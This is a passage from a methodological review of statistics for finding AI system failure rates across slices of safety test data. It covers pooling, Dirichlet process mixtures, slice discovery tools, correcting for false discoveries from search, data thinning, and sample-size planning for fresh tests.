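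Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two results equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. Under this rule, slices with less data are more likely to count as equivalent because their intervals are wider. A slice with 2 failures in 50 has an interval of 1.2% to 13.5%, so the rule would call it equivalent to a large group with an interval of 3% to 5%, even though the slice's failure rate could be 13%. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference is negligible, as Pilditch does. Even then, much of the apparent certainty can come from pooling. Pilditch found a negligible effect in six of nine conditions when testing them separately, and in all nine after partial pooling.

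There is good evidence that hierarchical models improve ordinary AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with three simpler methods. In tests of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of items. NIST, the US standards agency, found in its report AI 800-3 that a similar model gave about the same average scores as methods without a regression but estimated the uncertainty of those scores more efficiently.

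Pooling helps most when results are scarce and similar. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate each prompt's result separately and next run the prompt expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In two tests of AI agents, this method needed 43–44% fewer runs than dividing them evenly among the prompts. It had little advantage on a set of 100 harmful prompts because the language model responded to nearly all of them in the same way, a similarity that a hierarchical model could have used.

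### When a mixture improves on shrinkage

None of these studies compares shrinkage with a Dirichlet process mixture. The closest direct comparison is in *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials*, in which Lee, Che and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with few participants per site and fitted either a normal distribution of site effects or a Dirichlet process mixture. Neither was best throughout. Success depended largely on how much information the data contained within and between sites. They note that if the distribution of true effects has several peaks or long tails, estimates based on a normal distribution may still look normal.

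When the groups are real, a mixture can give more accurate estimates than linear shrinkage. Suppose again that 90% of slices fail 3% of the time and 10% fail 20% of the time, with 50 attempts per slice. Suppose too that each method knows the population values it needs. The root mean square error is then 2.9 percentage points for separate estimates, 2.5 for the best linear shrinkage towards the average and 1.4 for the mixture. For a slice with 10 failures, linear shrinkage gives 16% and the mixture gives 20%. A Dirichlet process mixture would gain less, because it has to learn the groups from the data.

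The count model's discreteness becomes a weakness if the true rates vary smoothly, because the model can describe a gradient only by splitting it into classes. Bi and colleagues distinguish continuous distributions, which represent graded variation, from discrete ones, which produce classes. A mixture of continuous distributions allows both.

Take six slices with 400 attempts each and observed failure rates of exactly 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. With α = 1 and a uniform base distribution, the count model gives these results:

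| Partition | Failure rates of the clusters | Posterior probability relative to a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All six together | 7% | 1 |
| Slices 1–2 and 3–6 | 3% and 9% | about 22,000 |
| Slices 1–3 and 4–6 | 4% and 10% | about 21,000 |
| All six separate | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% | about 5 |

Both two-cluster partitions are thousands of times as probable as the one that keeps all six rates distinct. An evaluator could easily report a safe type and a dangerous type, even though the rates rise in equal steps. The data also provide little evidence about where to make the cut. A cut between slices 3 and 4 makes the difference between them appear to be 6 percentage points instead of 2. Bi and colleagues likewise warn that cut points may be unstable and that units on either side of a boundary may be similar.

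The estimates are less affected than the partition. Averaged over the probable partitions, they are roughly 6% for slice 3 and 9% for slice 4. Empirical Bayes does slightly better, with 6.1% and 7.9%, and produces no spurious types. Evaluators who only need failure rates for known slices should therefore start with empirical Bayes or structured regression. A mixture is worth adding if they have reason to expect well-separated groups, and its components should allow some variation within each group, as Lee's do.

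### Searching for unknown slices

Slice discovery methods look for groups that nobody has defined in advance and that have high failure rates. The simplest ones calculate the failure rate for every combination of recorded attributes, discard combinations with too few cases and rank the rest. *Divisi*, the interactive tool mentioned in the previous section, belongs to this family.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with five values each produce 16,175 slices defined by up to three attributes. In a test of 1,000 cases, a slice defined by three attributes would contain only eight cases on average. Some of these slices will have high failure rates by chance, so evaluators have to correct for the size of the search, as the next section explains.

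Attribute search gives readable results, such as "long medical conversations in Swahili", and works well if the dangerous group matches a combination of recorded attributes. Otherwise, it can at best find slices where the group is unusually common.

Other methods cluster embeddings of the cases. A well-known early example, Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), fits a finite mixture in which each cluster has its own distribution of embeddings, of correct labels and of the model's predictions. Cases therefore tend to share a cluster if their embeddings are similar and the model makes the same mistakes on them. Profile regression uses the same basic idea, with recorded attributes instead of embeddings. With Domino, the analyst must choose the number of clusters and how much weight to give errors relative to content. Llewellyn and colleagues also cluster embeddings, but mainly to correct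 average scores.

Researchers can test such methods by creating data or models with a known weakness and checking whether the methods find it. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in 1,235 settings with natural images, medical images and time series. Their method, Domino, identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed most of them, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system has no dangerous group.

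People also have to understand the slices. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people a total of 40 slices from two discovery algorithms, one of them Domino, and asked them to suggest where an object detection model was failing. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but participants struggled to turn the examples into hypotheses. The same difficulty would arise with clusters from a Dirichlet process mixture, especially those from hdpGLM, which come without a description.

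### Searching for failure modes in language models

Newer methods write their own test cases, so they can find weaknesses that the original test missed. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds a search tree. At each step, the system either looks for a new topic or writes variations on an earlier question. It is more likely to pick questions whose variations have often caused failures, but it also tries those it has rarely explored. Another language model writes each new question and uses web search or code to check the correct answer.

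ProbeLLM then groups the failures. A language model describes each error, and ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN finds dense regions and leaves outliers unassigned, without needing the number of clusters in advance. Finally, a language model describes each cluster from its most typical failures and from failures near its edge. ProbeLLM pairs the failures near the edge with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, which helps show where the weakness ends.

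Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 models on questions derived from five benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, 71–90% of the generated questions caused errors, compared with 38–67% for AutoDetect, an earlier method. ProbeLLM found 19 clusters of failures for this model, with about 13 failures each, while the existing benchmarks gave four clusters with about 60 failures each.

ProbeLLM deliberately concentrates on difficult questions, so its error rates measure how well the search finds failures and are a poor guide to how often users would encounter them. A model with more clusters doesn't necessarily have more kinds of weakness. Across the tested models, the number of clusters was strongly correlated with the error rate (r = 0.86). Huang and colleagues conclude that weaker models have more diverse failures, but more failures also give the algorithm more points to cluster. The clusters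 also leave out 37% of the Llama failures, which counted as noise.

ProbeLLM covers only questions whose answers it can verify. A safety version would need a reliable judge of unsafe responses, and would find types of request rather than types of user, since it would write the requests itself.

A Dirichlet process mixture has two potential advantages over these searches. It can group requests that fail under similar conditions even if their wording is unrelated, and it gives a probability that any two units belong to the same group. But it needs repeated attempts or informative covariates, and it can't find weaknesses outside the existing test. Huang and colleagues didn't include a mixture among their baselines, so it isn't known which approach would find more real groups in the same safety data.

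| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Does it quantify uncertainty? | Can it find an unrecorded group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James–Stein | Known slices | A rate for each slice | No standard intervals | No |
| Empirical Bayes | Known slices | A rate for each slice | Partly; simple versions treat the estimated variance as exact | No |
| Structured regression | Known slices and their attributes | A rate for each slice, and tests of which attributes matter | Yes, for the rates | No |
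| HiBayES | Groups fixed beforehand | Rates and effects at each level | Yes, given the groups | No |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Slice results, repeated attempts or informative covariates, plus priors | Rates or effects, and probable clusters | Yes, including cluster membership | Yes, if the group leaves a pattern in the results |
| Attribute search | Recorded attributes for each case | A ranked list of slices | Only with a correction for the search | No, except through related attributes |
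| Domino | Embeddings, correct labels and predictions | Clusters of similar cases with similar errors | Membership probabilities, for a fixed number of clusters | Yes, if its cases have similar embeddings |
| ProbeLLM | Starting questions, verifiable answers and access to the tested model | New failures and descriptions of their clusters | No | Yes, for types of question but not types of user |

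## False discoveries from searching and testing on the same results

Even if an AI system fails equally often on every kind of request, a thorough search of its test results will find groups of requests on which it seems to fail unusually often. These false discoveries have four sources, and correcting for one doesn't correct for the others.

The most familiar source of false discoveries is testing many slices. Suppose there are 200 slices with 50 attempts each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 5%. Each slice then has a 3.8% chance of six or more failures, so evaluators who flag every slice with at least six will flag about eight.

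The number of possible partitions grows much faster than the number of slices. Twenty slices have about 52 trillion possible partitions, and some of these will fit random results well.

Evaluators can also search over outcomes and model settings. With three definitions of an unsafe response, four priors and two summary methods, they have 24 analyses to choose from. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a survey in which 52% of babies born to "very attractive" people were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else (p = 0.015). The paper counts 20 comparisons that the same data allowed, so one statistically significant result isn't surprising.

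Evaluators may test clusters on the same results used to form them. A clustering algorithm groups slices with similar failure counts, so its clusters will have different observed failure rates even if all the true rates are equal.

### Two hundred identical slices

Take the same 200 slices, sort them by their number of failures and cut the list in the middle. The better half will have about 129 failures in 5,000 attempts (2.6%) and the worse half about 371 (7.4%). The usual test divides this difference by its standard error:

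z = (0.0742 − 0.0258) / √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 5,000) ≈ 11.

If evaluators had chosen the halves without looking at the failures, z would be beyond ±2 only about 5% of the time. The normal approximation behind the z-score gives inaccurate probabilities this far from zero, but an exact test would also give overwhelming evidence of a difference. Yet the halves don't differ, and fifty new attempts in every slice would give both a failure rate of about 5%.

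More attempts per slice wouldn't prevent the error. With 500 per slice, the sorted halves would have rates of about 4.2% and 5.8%, and z would still be about 11. For J identical slices, z is roughly 0.8√J, so searching more slices makes the false result look stronger.

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, demonstrated the same problem by drawing 200 values from one normal distribution, dividing them into two clusters with a standard algorithm, and comparing the clusters with a t-test. Across 2,000 simulations, the p-values were much too small.

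### How the prior limits false clusters

A Dirichlet process mixture is less prone to this mistake. Under the count model with α = 1 and a uniform base distribution, the sorted halves predict the 200 results about 10²⁶ times better than a single cluster does. But there are more than 10⁵⁸ ways to divide 200 slices into equal halves, and the prior probability of a single cluster is about 10⁶¹ times that of this particular division. The single cluster therefore remains about 10³⁵ times more probable.

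This penalty comes from the prior on partitions. Bayesian models also penalize complexity in another way, because a model with more parameters spreads its predictions over more possible results. This second penalty doesn't correct for the size of the search. As Scott and Berger (2010) explain in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, the Bayes factor between two fixed models stays the same however many other models an analyst considers, so only the models' prior probabilities can make that correction.

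Scott and Berger study regressions in which an analyst doesn't know which of m variables matter. If each variable has an independent prior probability of one half, there is no correction. If the analyst instead treats this probability as unknown, with a uniform prior, a model with k variables has prior probability

1/(m + 1) × 1/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from m. The prior odds against adding a first particular variable are then 30 to 1 when there are 30 candidates and 60 to 1 when there are 60.

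In one simulation, Scott and Berger mixed 10 real variables with 90 that were pure noise. The uncorrected analysis selected 7 real variables and 10 noise variables, while the corrected analysis selected only 4 real variables and no noise variables. A search for dangerous slices involves the same trade-off, because a prior strict enough to prevent false alarms also hides moderate differences.

The Dirichlet process has a similar correction built in. At α = 1, the prior odds against separating one particular slice from all the others are 19 to 1 with 20 slices and 199 to 1 with 200, so the combined odds of all such splits stay close to even.

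How well this works depends on α. In *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022), van den Bergh and Dablander simulated between two and ten groups with equal means and 100 observations each. They counted a false discovery whenever the posterior probability that two groups differed was above one half. A prior that gives every partition the same probability quickly led to false discoveries as the number of groups grew. A Dirichlet process with α set to make "all equal" and "all different" equally probable, as Gopalan and Berry proposed in 1998, also did this and was about as bad as making no correction. The results were better at α = 1, and α = 0.5 controlled the errors well.

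These results make sense given how probable each prior makes it that two groups differ. Under a Dirichlet process, this probability is α/(1 + α), which is 33% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 1. With ten groups, Gopalan and Berry's rule gives α ≈ 4.1 and a probability of 81%, while the uniform prior on partitions gives 82%. An analyst who uses either of these starts out believing that any two groups probably differ.

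The stricter priors missed more real differences. The priors that controlled errors well when all groups were equal also made more errors when some groups differed. Van den Bergh and Dablander conclude that no method was best in every setting.

### How pooling reduces false alarms

Gelman and colleagues argue that analysts who use a multilevel model, which partially pools the groups, usually need no separate correction. They reject the standard aim of avoiding false positives when all effects are exactly equal, because effects rarely are. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly overstating its size.

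A classical correction leaves the estimates where they are and widens their intervals. A multilevel model instead moves the estimates towards each other. For two slices with the same sampling variance s², and true rates that vary with variance σ², the z-score for their difference becomes

pooled z = z × √[σ² / (σ² + s²)].

The factor is the square root of informativeness. With 50 attempts per slice and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in the true rates, the factor is 0.70, so a z-score of 2.5 falls to 1.75. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the factor is 0.31 and the same z-score falls to 0.8. The correction is therefore strongest when the slices' true rates differ least, which is also when false alarms are the greatest concern.

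Gelman and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data resembling a study of test coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18 points. In 1,000 simulations, the separate estimates produced at least one statistically significant difference between schools 47% of the time, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. The significant differences had the correct sign 63% of the time with separate estimates and 89% of the time with the multilevel model.

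This argument assumes that all units share one smooth distribution of effects. A Dirichlet process mixture gives less of this protection because it mainly pools slices within clusters. In the count model with a uniform base distribution, a slice with 10 failures in 50 that is alone in its cluster has an estimated failure rate of 21%, slightly above the observed 20%. Once the model has separated an extreme slice, pooling no longer pulls its estimate toward those of other slices, so almost all the protection must come from the prior on partitions.

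### Dirichlet process clustering as a multiple test

Clustering can also make a search more sensitive. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Clustering Treatment Effects* (Dahl and Newton, 2007) studied experiments that measure thousands of genes to find those whose activity changes under treatment. The treatment has the same effects on all genes in a cluster, so data on one gene help to test the others.

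Dahl and Newton's simplest illustration gives each unit a z-score with a true mean of 0.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a unit 13% of the time. If the unit is known to share its effect with nine others, combining the ten z-scores raises this to 47%. In practice the clusters have to be estimated, and mistakes add noise. In one of their examples, with clusters of 30, using estimated clusters improved the test only if fewer than 22% of the decisions about which units belonged together were wrong.

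They then simulated data sets of 1,200 genes, 300 of which really responded to treatment. A Dirichlet process mixture ranked the genes, as did two established methods that ignore clusters, and Dahl and Newton compared the share of false discoveries among the top 1 to 200 genes on each list:

| True clusters | Result for the Dirichlet process mixture |
|---|---|
| 12 clusters of 100 genes | Substantially fewer false discoveries than both other methods |
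| 60 clusters of 20 | Fewer, by a smaller margin |
| 240 clusters of 5 | About the same |
| No clusters | Slightly more, especially near the top of the list |

A safety test with 20 or 30 slices is closest to the third row, because a dangerous cluster would probably contain only a few slices. Clustering is unlikely to improve evaluators' rankings much unless they have hundreds of units, such as individual prompts. The simulation also favours the model, because the data came from the same family of distributions that the model assumes.

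The gene rankings were fairly stable when Dahl and Newton varied the prior settings on part of a real data set from mouse hearts. Varying the prior expected number of clusters from 25 to about 60, with the other settings at their defaults, changed at most one of the top 50 genes. Changing the prior weight on the effects and their precision replaced up to 11 of the 50.

But a ranking doesn't show where to stop, and their software doesn't calculate the probability that a gene is unaffected. With a continuous base distribution, the prior probability that an effect is exactly zero is zero. Dahl, Kim and Vannucci (2009), in *Spiked Dirichlet process prior for Bayesian multiple hypothesis testing*, solve this with a base distribution that puts some probability on a single value. Evaluators could make that value a covariate effect of zero and calculate the probability that, for example, conversation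 length makes no difference in a slice.

### Where the protection ends

*Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how people and language models interpret scientific claims, relies on Gelman and colleagues' argument. It makes no further correction for multiple comparisons because its multilevel models pool the estimates. Its analyses were also preregistered, which matters because a multilevel model can only correct for the comparisons it includes.

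If evaluators change the prior, the judge or the definition of failure until a dangerous cluster appears, the final posterior does not account for the earlier attempts. With 20 independent analyses that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Analyses of the same results are correlated, so the actual chance would usually be lower, but it could still be well above 5%. Lee's simulations showed that the number of clusters can depend heavily on the prior, so an analyst who keeps trying priors has a good chance of finding one that gives the desired answer.

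The model's protection against false discoveries also assumes that errors are independent. If errors are correlated across paraphrases, as in the earlier example, two unlucky requests can be enough to give an ordinary slice its own cluster.

*Bayesian Supervised Causal Clustering* (2026) tests a mixture model on simulated patients who all belong to one group and get no benefit from treatment. The model can still split them into clusters with similar covariates but opposite treatment effects. These differences may disappear in separate test data.

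### Flagging slices by the false discovery rate

Evaluators who test many slices can accept some false alarms if they know roughly how many to expect. The false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. Controlling it is less strict than trying to avoid even one false positive. In an example from Gelman and colleagues with eight sites, seven effects were significant without a correction, six with a false discovery rate of 5%, and five with the Bonferroni correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

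A Bayesian model makes the calculation easy. Evaluators first decide what counts as dangerous, such as a failure rate above 10%. For each slice j, the model gives a posterior probability pⱼ that the true rate is above this limit, so flagging the slice has a probability of 1 − pⱼ of being a mistake. The expected false discovery rate of a list is the average of 1 − pⱼ over the slices on it. For eight invented slices in order of probability:

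| Slice | Probability that the rate is above 10% | Expected false discovery rate if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| B | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| C | 0.93 | 3.7% |
| D | 0.88 | 5.8% |
| E | 0.74 | 9.8% |
| F | 0.52 | 16.2% |
| G | 0.20 | 25.3% |
| H | 0.06 | 33.9% |

With a limit of 10%, evaluators would flag slices A to E and expect about half a false alarm among the five. The limit applies to the whole list, so a single slice can exceed it, as slice E does with a 26% chance of being a false alarm. The expected number of dangerous slices that the list misses is 0.78, the sum of the remaining slices' probabilities. If follow-up tests require few resources, a limit of 20% would be reasonable, since it adds slice F and reduces the expected number of misses to 0.26.

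These figures are only as accurate as the posterior probabilities. If the model does not account for correlation between paraphrases, slice A's real chance of being a false alarm could be much higher than 1%. Evaluators can check the probabilities on simulated results by comparing the expected false discovery rate with the actual share of false alarms.

Tests with several outcomes need another step. In *A two-step hierarchical hypothesis set testing framework*, Li and Ghosh (2014) treat all the hypotheses about one gene as a set and control the false discovery rate across sets, assuming independence. Evaluators could likewise first test whether a slice is unusual on any outcome, such as privacy violations or dangerous instructions, and if so, test which outcomes are responsible.

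### Tests that account for the clustering

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show that finding clusters in one set of data and testing them on another does not prevent false discoveries if the second set's observed values also determine which clusters its members join. With the 200 identical slices, evaluators could learn from the first 100 that the clusters divide at a failure rate of about 5%. If they then sort the other 100 by their own failure rates and compare the two groups, z will be about 8.

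A selective test uses all the data. It compares the observed difference between two clusters with the differences expected if their true means were equal, counting only data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same clusters. For example, a z-score beyond ±2.5 normally has a probability of 1.24%. If the algorithm reports a pair of clusters only when z is beyond ±2.2, which has a probability of 2.78%, the correct p-value is 1.24/2.78, or about 45%.

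Gao and colleagues calculate exact p-values of this kind for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) does the same for k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to single variables. Gao and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed observations with a known variance. In practice the variance has to be estimated, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) finds that estimating it involves a trade-off between preventing false positives and detecting real differences. None of these tests covers a Dirichlet process mixture of failure counts.

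### Data thinning

Data thinning divides each slice's results instead of dividing the slices. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can split a binomial count into two independent counts with the same underlying rate. For a slice with 8 failures in 50 attempts, evaluators choose 25 attempts at random and count the failures in each half, which might give 5 in one and 3 in the other. They form clusters from the first half of every slice's attempts and test them on the second. With the 200 identical slices, the clusters' failure rates would not differ systematically in the second halves.

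Thinning leaves less information for finding clusters. If true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 5%, halving the attempts from 50 to 25 lowers informativeness from 0.49 to 0.32. Thinning also can't divide a single yes-or-no response, so it doesn't work for questions that the testers asked only once.

The attempts must be independent given the slice's failure rate. If paraphrases of one request appear in both halves, a request that happens to cause failures can create a cluster in the first half and appear to confirm it in the second. Evaluators should therefore put all paraphrases of a request in the same half.

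Thinning an estimated covariate effect requires its sampling variance, and using the wrong value makes the halves dependent. With the earlier figures of five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is 1.8 times the value that assumes independence. If the smaller value is used for thinning, the errors in two equal halves have a correlation of about 0.29, according to formulas from Neufeld and colleagues.

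*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) uses examples from gene data, where each cell provides one observation and the variance may differ between clusters. To thin such data correctly, analysts need the variance within each true cluster, but they can't calculate it until they know the clusters. Using the overall variance instead led to false positives. Failure counts avoid this problem because thinning them requires only the number of attempts.

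A single random split can also give an unrepresentative result by chance. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds on average over possible data sets, not for the one an analyst has. Evaluators should fix the split in advance, because trying several and reporting the best would create another multiplicity problem.

### Calibration against data without clusters

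The third approach works with any clustering method. Evaluators simulate many data sets without clusters, run the complete analysis on each and record how strong the apparent clusters are. If 30 of 1,000 simulated data sets produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 3%. Bi and colleagues describe ClusterDE, which does this for gene data. The simulation can include every step of the analysis, even a search over several priors, if evaluators can write the search as a fixed procedure.

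The result depends on what "without clusters" means. If all 200 slices have a true failure rate of 5%, the gap between the sorted halves is about 4.9 percentage points. If their true rates follow a smooth beta distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap is about 6.4 points. Compared with simulations that give every slice the same rate, a 6.4-point gap would look like overwhelming evidence of two groups, even though the rates only vary smoothly. The simulated data should therefore include as much smooth variation and correlation between paraphrases as the real results do.

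### New responses and new prompts

Evaluators can easily collect more data from an AI system, so they can also test a suspected cluster on data that wasn't used to find it. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether they repeat the old prompts or write new ones.

New responses to the same prompts show whether a high failure rate came from bad luck in the original responses, but not whether it came from bad luck in the choice of prompts. If a slice has ten prompts, two that always fail and eight that never do, repeating them will give a failure rate of 20% every time. If only 6% of all prompts of that type fail, a large set of new ones will show that the type is no more dangerous than average.

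Evaluators can test whether the danger extends beyond the original wording with new prompts of the same kind. To decide which new prompts belong to the cluster, they need a rule that doesn't depend on whether the system failed, such as "the user asks on behalf of someone else." For a cluster from hdpGLM, they first have to work out such a rule from the transcripts.

Bi and colleagues similarly distinguish the average of the particular units in a cluster, the average of everything that fits a fixed rule, and the average of a component in the population. We can measure the first average with new responses and the second with new prompts. Neither measurement proves that the rule matches a true component. That may not matter in practice, since a rule that reliably identifies dangerous requests is useful even if it doesn't match one.

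Both kinds of fresh test would miss some errors. If an automated judge wrongly marks safe medical advice as unsafe, it will do so again with new prompts, so people should score at least some of the new responses. If evaluators wrote the new prompts themselves, the results still don't show how often real users send such requests.

### A protocol for a fresh test

1. Before testing, write down the covariates, the slices, the definition of an unsafe response and the smallest difference in failure rates that would matter.
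2. Choose one main model, with its priors and summary method, and list the alternatives that will serve as sensitivity checks.
3. Run this analysis on simulated results without groups, and change it if it gives too many false alarms.
4. Set aside some requests for the fresh test, keeping all paraphrases of a request together.
5. Run the test with repeated attempts, fit the model and flag clusters using a false discovery rate chosen in advance. Report every fit, including those that found nothing.
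6. Turn each flagged cluster into a written rule that someone who hasn't seen the failures can apply to a new request.
7. Repeat the original prompts in the cluster, and drop the cluster if its failure rate falls to the ordinary level.
8. Apply the rule to the requests set aside and write more if necessary. Test the same version of the system on requests inside and outside the cluster, and have raters score the responses without knowing which group they came from.
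9. Make one comparison for each rule and report the difference with its interval, whatever the result.

The last comparison needs far more attempts than a typical slice contains. To distinguish a true failure rate of 9% from one of 3%, with an 80% chance of success and a two-sided 5% test, evaluators need n responses in each group:

n = [1.96√(2 × 0.06 × 0.94) + 0.84√(0.09 × 0.91 + 0.03 × 0.97)]² / 0.06² ≈ 245.

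This is again a normal approximation, and an exact test needs about 280 responses per group. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the approximation gives 328 per group. With 50 per group, the test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time.

These numbers assume one independent response per request. If each request has five paraphrases whose responses have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 245 to 441 responses per group. Testing three suspected clusters with a Bonferroni correction raises it from 245 to about 327 per group for each cluster.

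Evaluators should also plan for a smaller difference than they first saw, because a search tends to pick out groups whose observed rates are higher than their true rates. If the true rate is 7% instead of 9%, the test needs about 465 responses per group, and a test with 245 per group would detect the difference only about half the time.

A test on fresh data can be informative even if the result isn't statistically significant. If 12 of 245 responses fail inside the suspected cluster and 8 of 245 fail outside it, the estimated difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 5.1. This is good evidence against a six-point difference, but the cluster's failure rate could still be four points higher than that of other requests.
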